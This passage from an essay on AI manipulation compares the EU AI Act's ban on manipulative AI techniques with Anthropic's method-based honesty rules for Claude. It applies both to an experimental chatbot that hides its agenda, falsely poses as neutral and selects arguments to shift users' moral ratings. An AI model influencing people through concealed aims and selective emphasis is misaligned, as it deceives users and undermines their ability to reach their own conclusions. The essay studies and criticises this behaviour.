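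A thumbs-up therefore shows mainly that the user was pleased at the time. It shows less than Helen's approval of her adoption letter, because Helen had lived with the result for years, while a user may rate Claude's advice before acting on it. The user's rating still has some value. She may have had a good reason to want a clear answer, and the researchers allow that people may like to defer. They also could not know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. As with the as-judged-by-themselves test, regret is better evidence, although someone who never realises that her beliefs are false will not feel it.

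Developers use human feedback in training, so users' ratings can reward a system for changing its users. Sharma and colleagues tested one scoring model of the kind that Anthropic trains to predict which answers people will prefer. On 360 invented prompts, selecting the highest-scoring answers did not much change the proportion that took over the user's judgement. Users seemed to like such answers, but the model's scores neither favoured nor reliably discouraged them.

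### A rule that requires manipulation and harm

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a hybrid account of wrongful influence. Its prohibition in Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, which means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. The practice must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it, as the law firm Wiggin explains.

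The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions on 4 February 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*). They are not binding, and commentators disagree about what they require. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads them as prohibiting a company's use of purposefully manipulative techniques only if the company intends significant physical, psychological, financial or economic harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the prohibition applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. The Act's wording favours the second reading, because it covers systems that have the "effect" of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective.

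The experiment took place outside the European Union, so suppose that a company offers the same chatbot to the public in France.

| What the rule requires | Does the chatbot meet the requirement? |
|---|---|
| Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | Yes |
| It uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably, since it poses as neutral and hides its aim, though its individual arguments may be sound |
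| Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially | Doubtful, since the experiment measured ratings and not what people did |
| It appreciably impairs informed decisions and leads people to make different ones | Unclear, since it offers relevant considerations but selects them to suit its aim |
| It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Probably not, if people only become slightly more lenient about favouritism at work |

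The chatbot would probably be legal under this rule. If it used the same technique to make women more tolerant of violent husbands, it could easily meet every requirement for a ban. The law would then treat two uses of one technique differently because of their effects on people, as a hybrid account should.

The harm requirement excludes many cases. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, including one that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. This closely resembles the hypnotist who secretly makes Ruth love running. If an AI system did the hypnotising, the rule would cover only one of Ruth's four original cases, the covert hypnosis that leads to ruinous gambling. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes the rule as concerned with covert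 influence and people's cognitive autonomy. But someone can lose control over her own values without suffering any other significant harm, and it is at best unclear whether that loss alone would meet the harm requirement.

The rule also fits changes in behaviour better than changes in values. If a chatbot gradually made someone care less about his friends, it might be years before this led him to make a decision that anyone could identify. And a slight shift in the attitudes of millions of people could matter to a country without significantly harming any of them. The Act also has general exemptions, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that the one for national security covers the prohibited practices.

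### A rule about method alone

Anthropic also publishes rules for its own model, Claude, in a document it calls a constitution. The section on honesty says that Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence, giving sound arguments, or appealing to emotions in ways that are accurate and relevant. Claude should also have no hidden agendas and should respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. The document defines manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency".

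This is a process account, and it uses the idea of bypassing that Mele applied to Beth. Because the definition relies on the word "illegitimate", applying it depends mostly on the list of acceptable methods. The list helps with easy cases. It rules out subliminal messages to smokers, which the guidelines to the Act treat as unlikely to do significant harm, without requiring anyone to show that a smoker was worse off.

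The Hong Kong chatbot breaks these rules too. Its arguments might be acceptable one at a time, but it has a hidden agenda and falsely presents itself as neutral. The constitution also counts selective emphasis as deception when someone uses it to create a false impression. The chatbot breaks the rules regardless of how far Mei's rating moved, or in which direction.

However, the constitution lets Claude argue for a view it doesn't hold if the user asks and both understand what is going on. Mei could ask Claude for the best case that she is being too hard on the manager. She might then read the same points about family pressure and move from 8 to 7.5, as she might have done in Hong Kong, without anyone manipulating her.

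The constitution justifies these rules partly by appeal to outcomes. Claude talks to so many people that pushing them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. A rule about method can address this risk in each conversation, where the harm may be too small to see.

A company's published rules describe how it wants its model to behave, but the model may behave differently. Claude's confident verdicts about users' partners fit poorly with the aim of encouraging people to think for themselves. But they don't show that Claude was breaking Anthropic's constitution, because the conversations took place in December 2025 and the constitution was published the following month. An honest verdict also isn't manipulation just because the user accepts it too readily.

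The honesty rules also don't prohibit a good process that has a bad result. An assistant that gave Ruth an honest account of roulette would not have manipulated her, even if she later lost her house. Article 5(1)(a) wouldn't apply either, because it requires a manipulative technique as well as harm. Anthropic's constitution has separate principles about avoiding harm, so as a whole it is not a pure process account.
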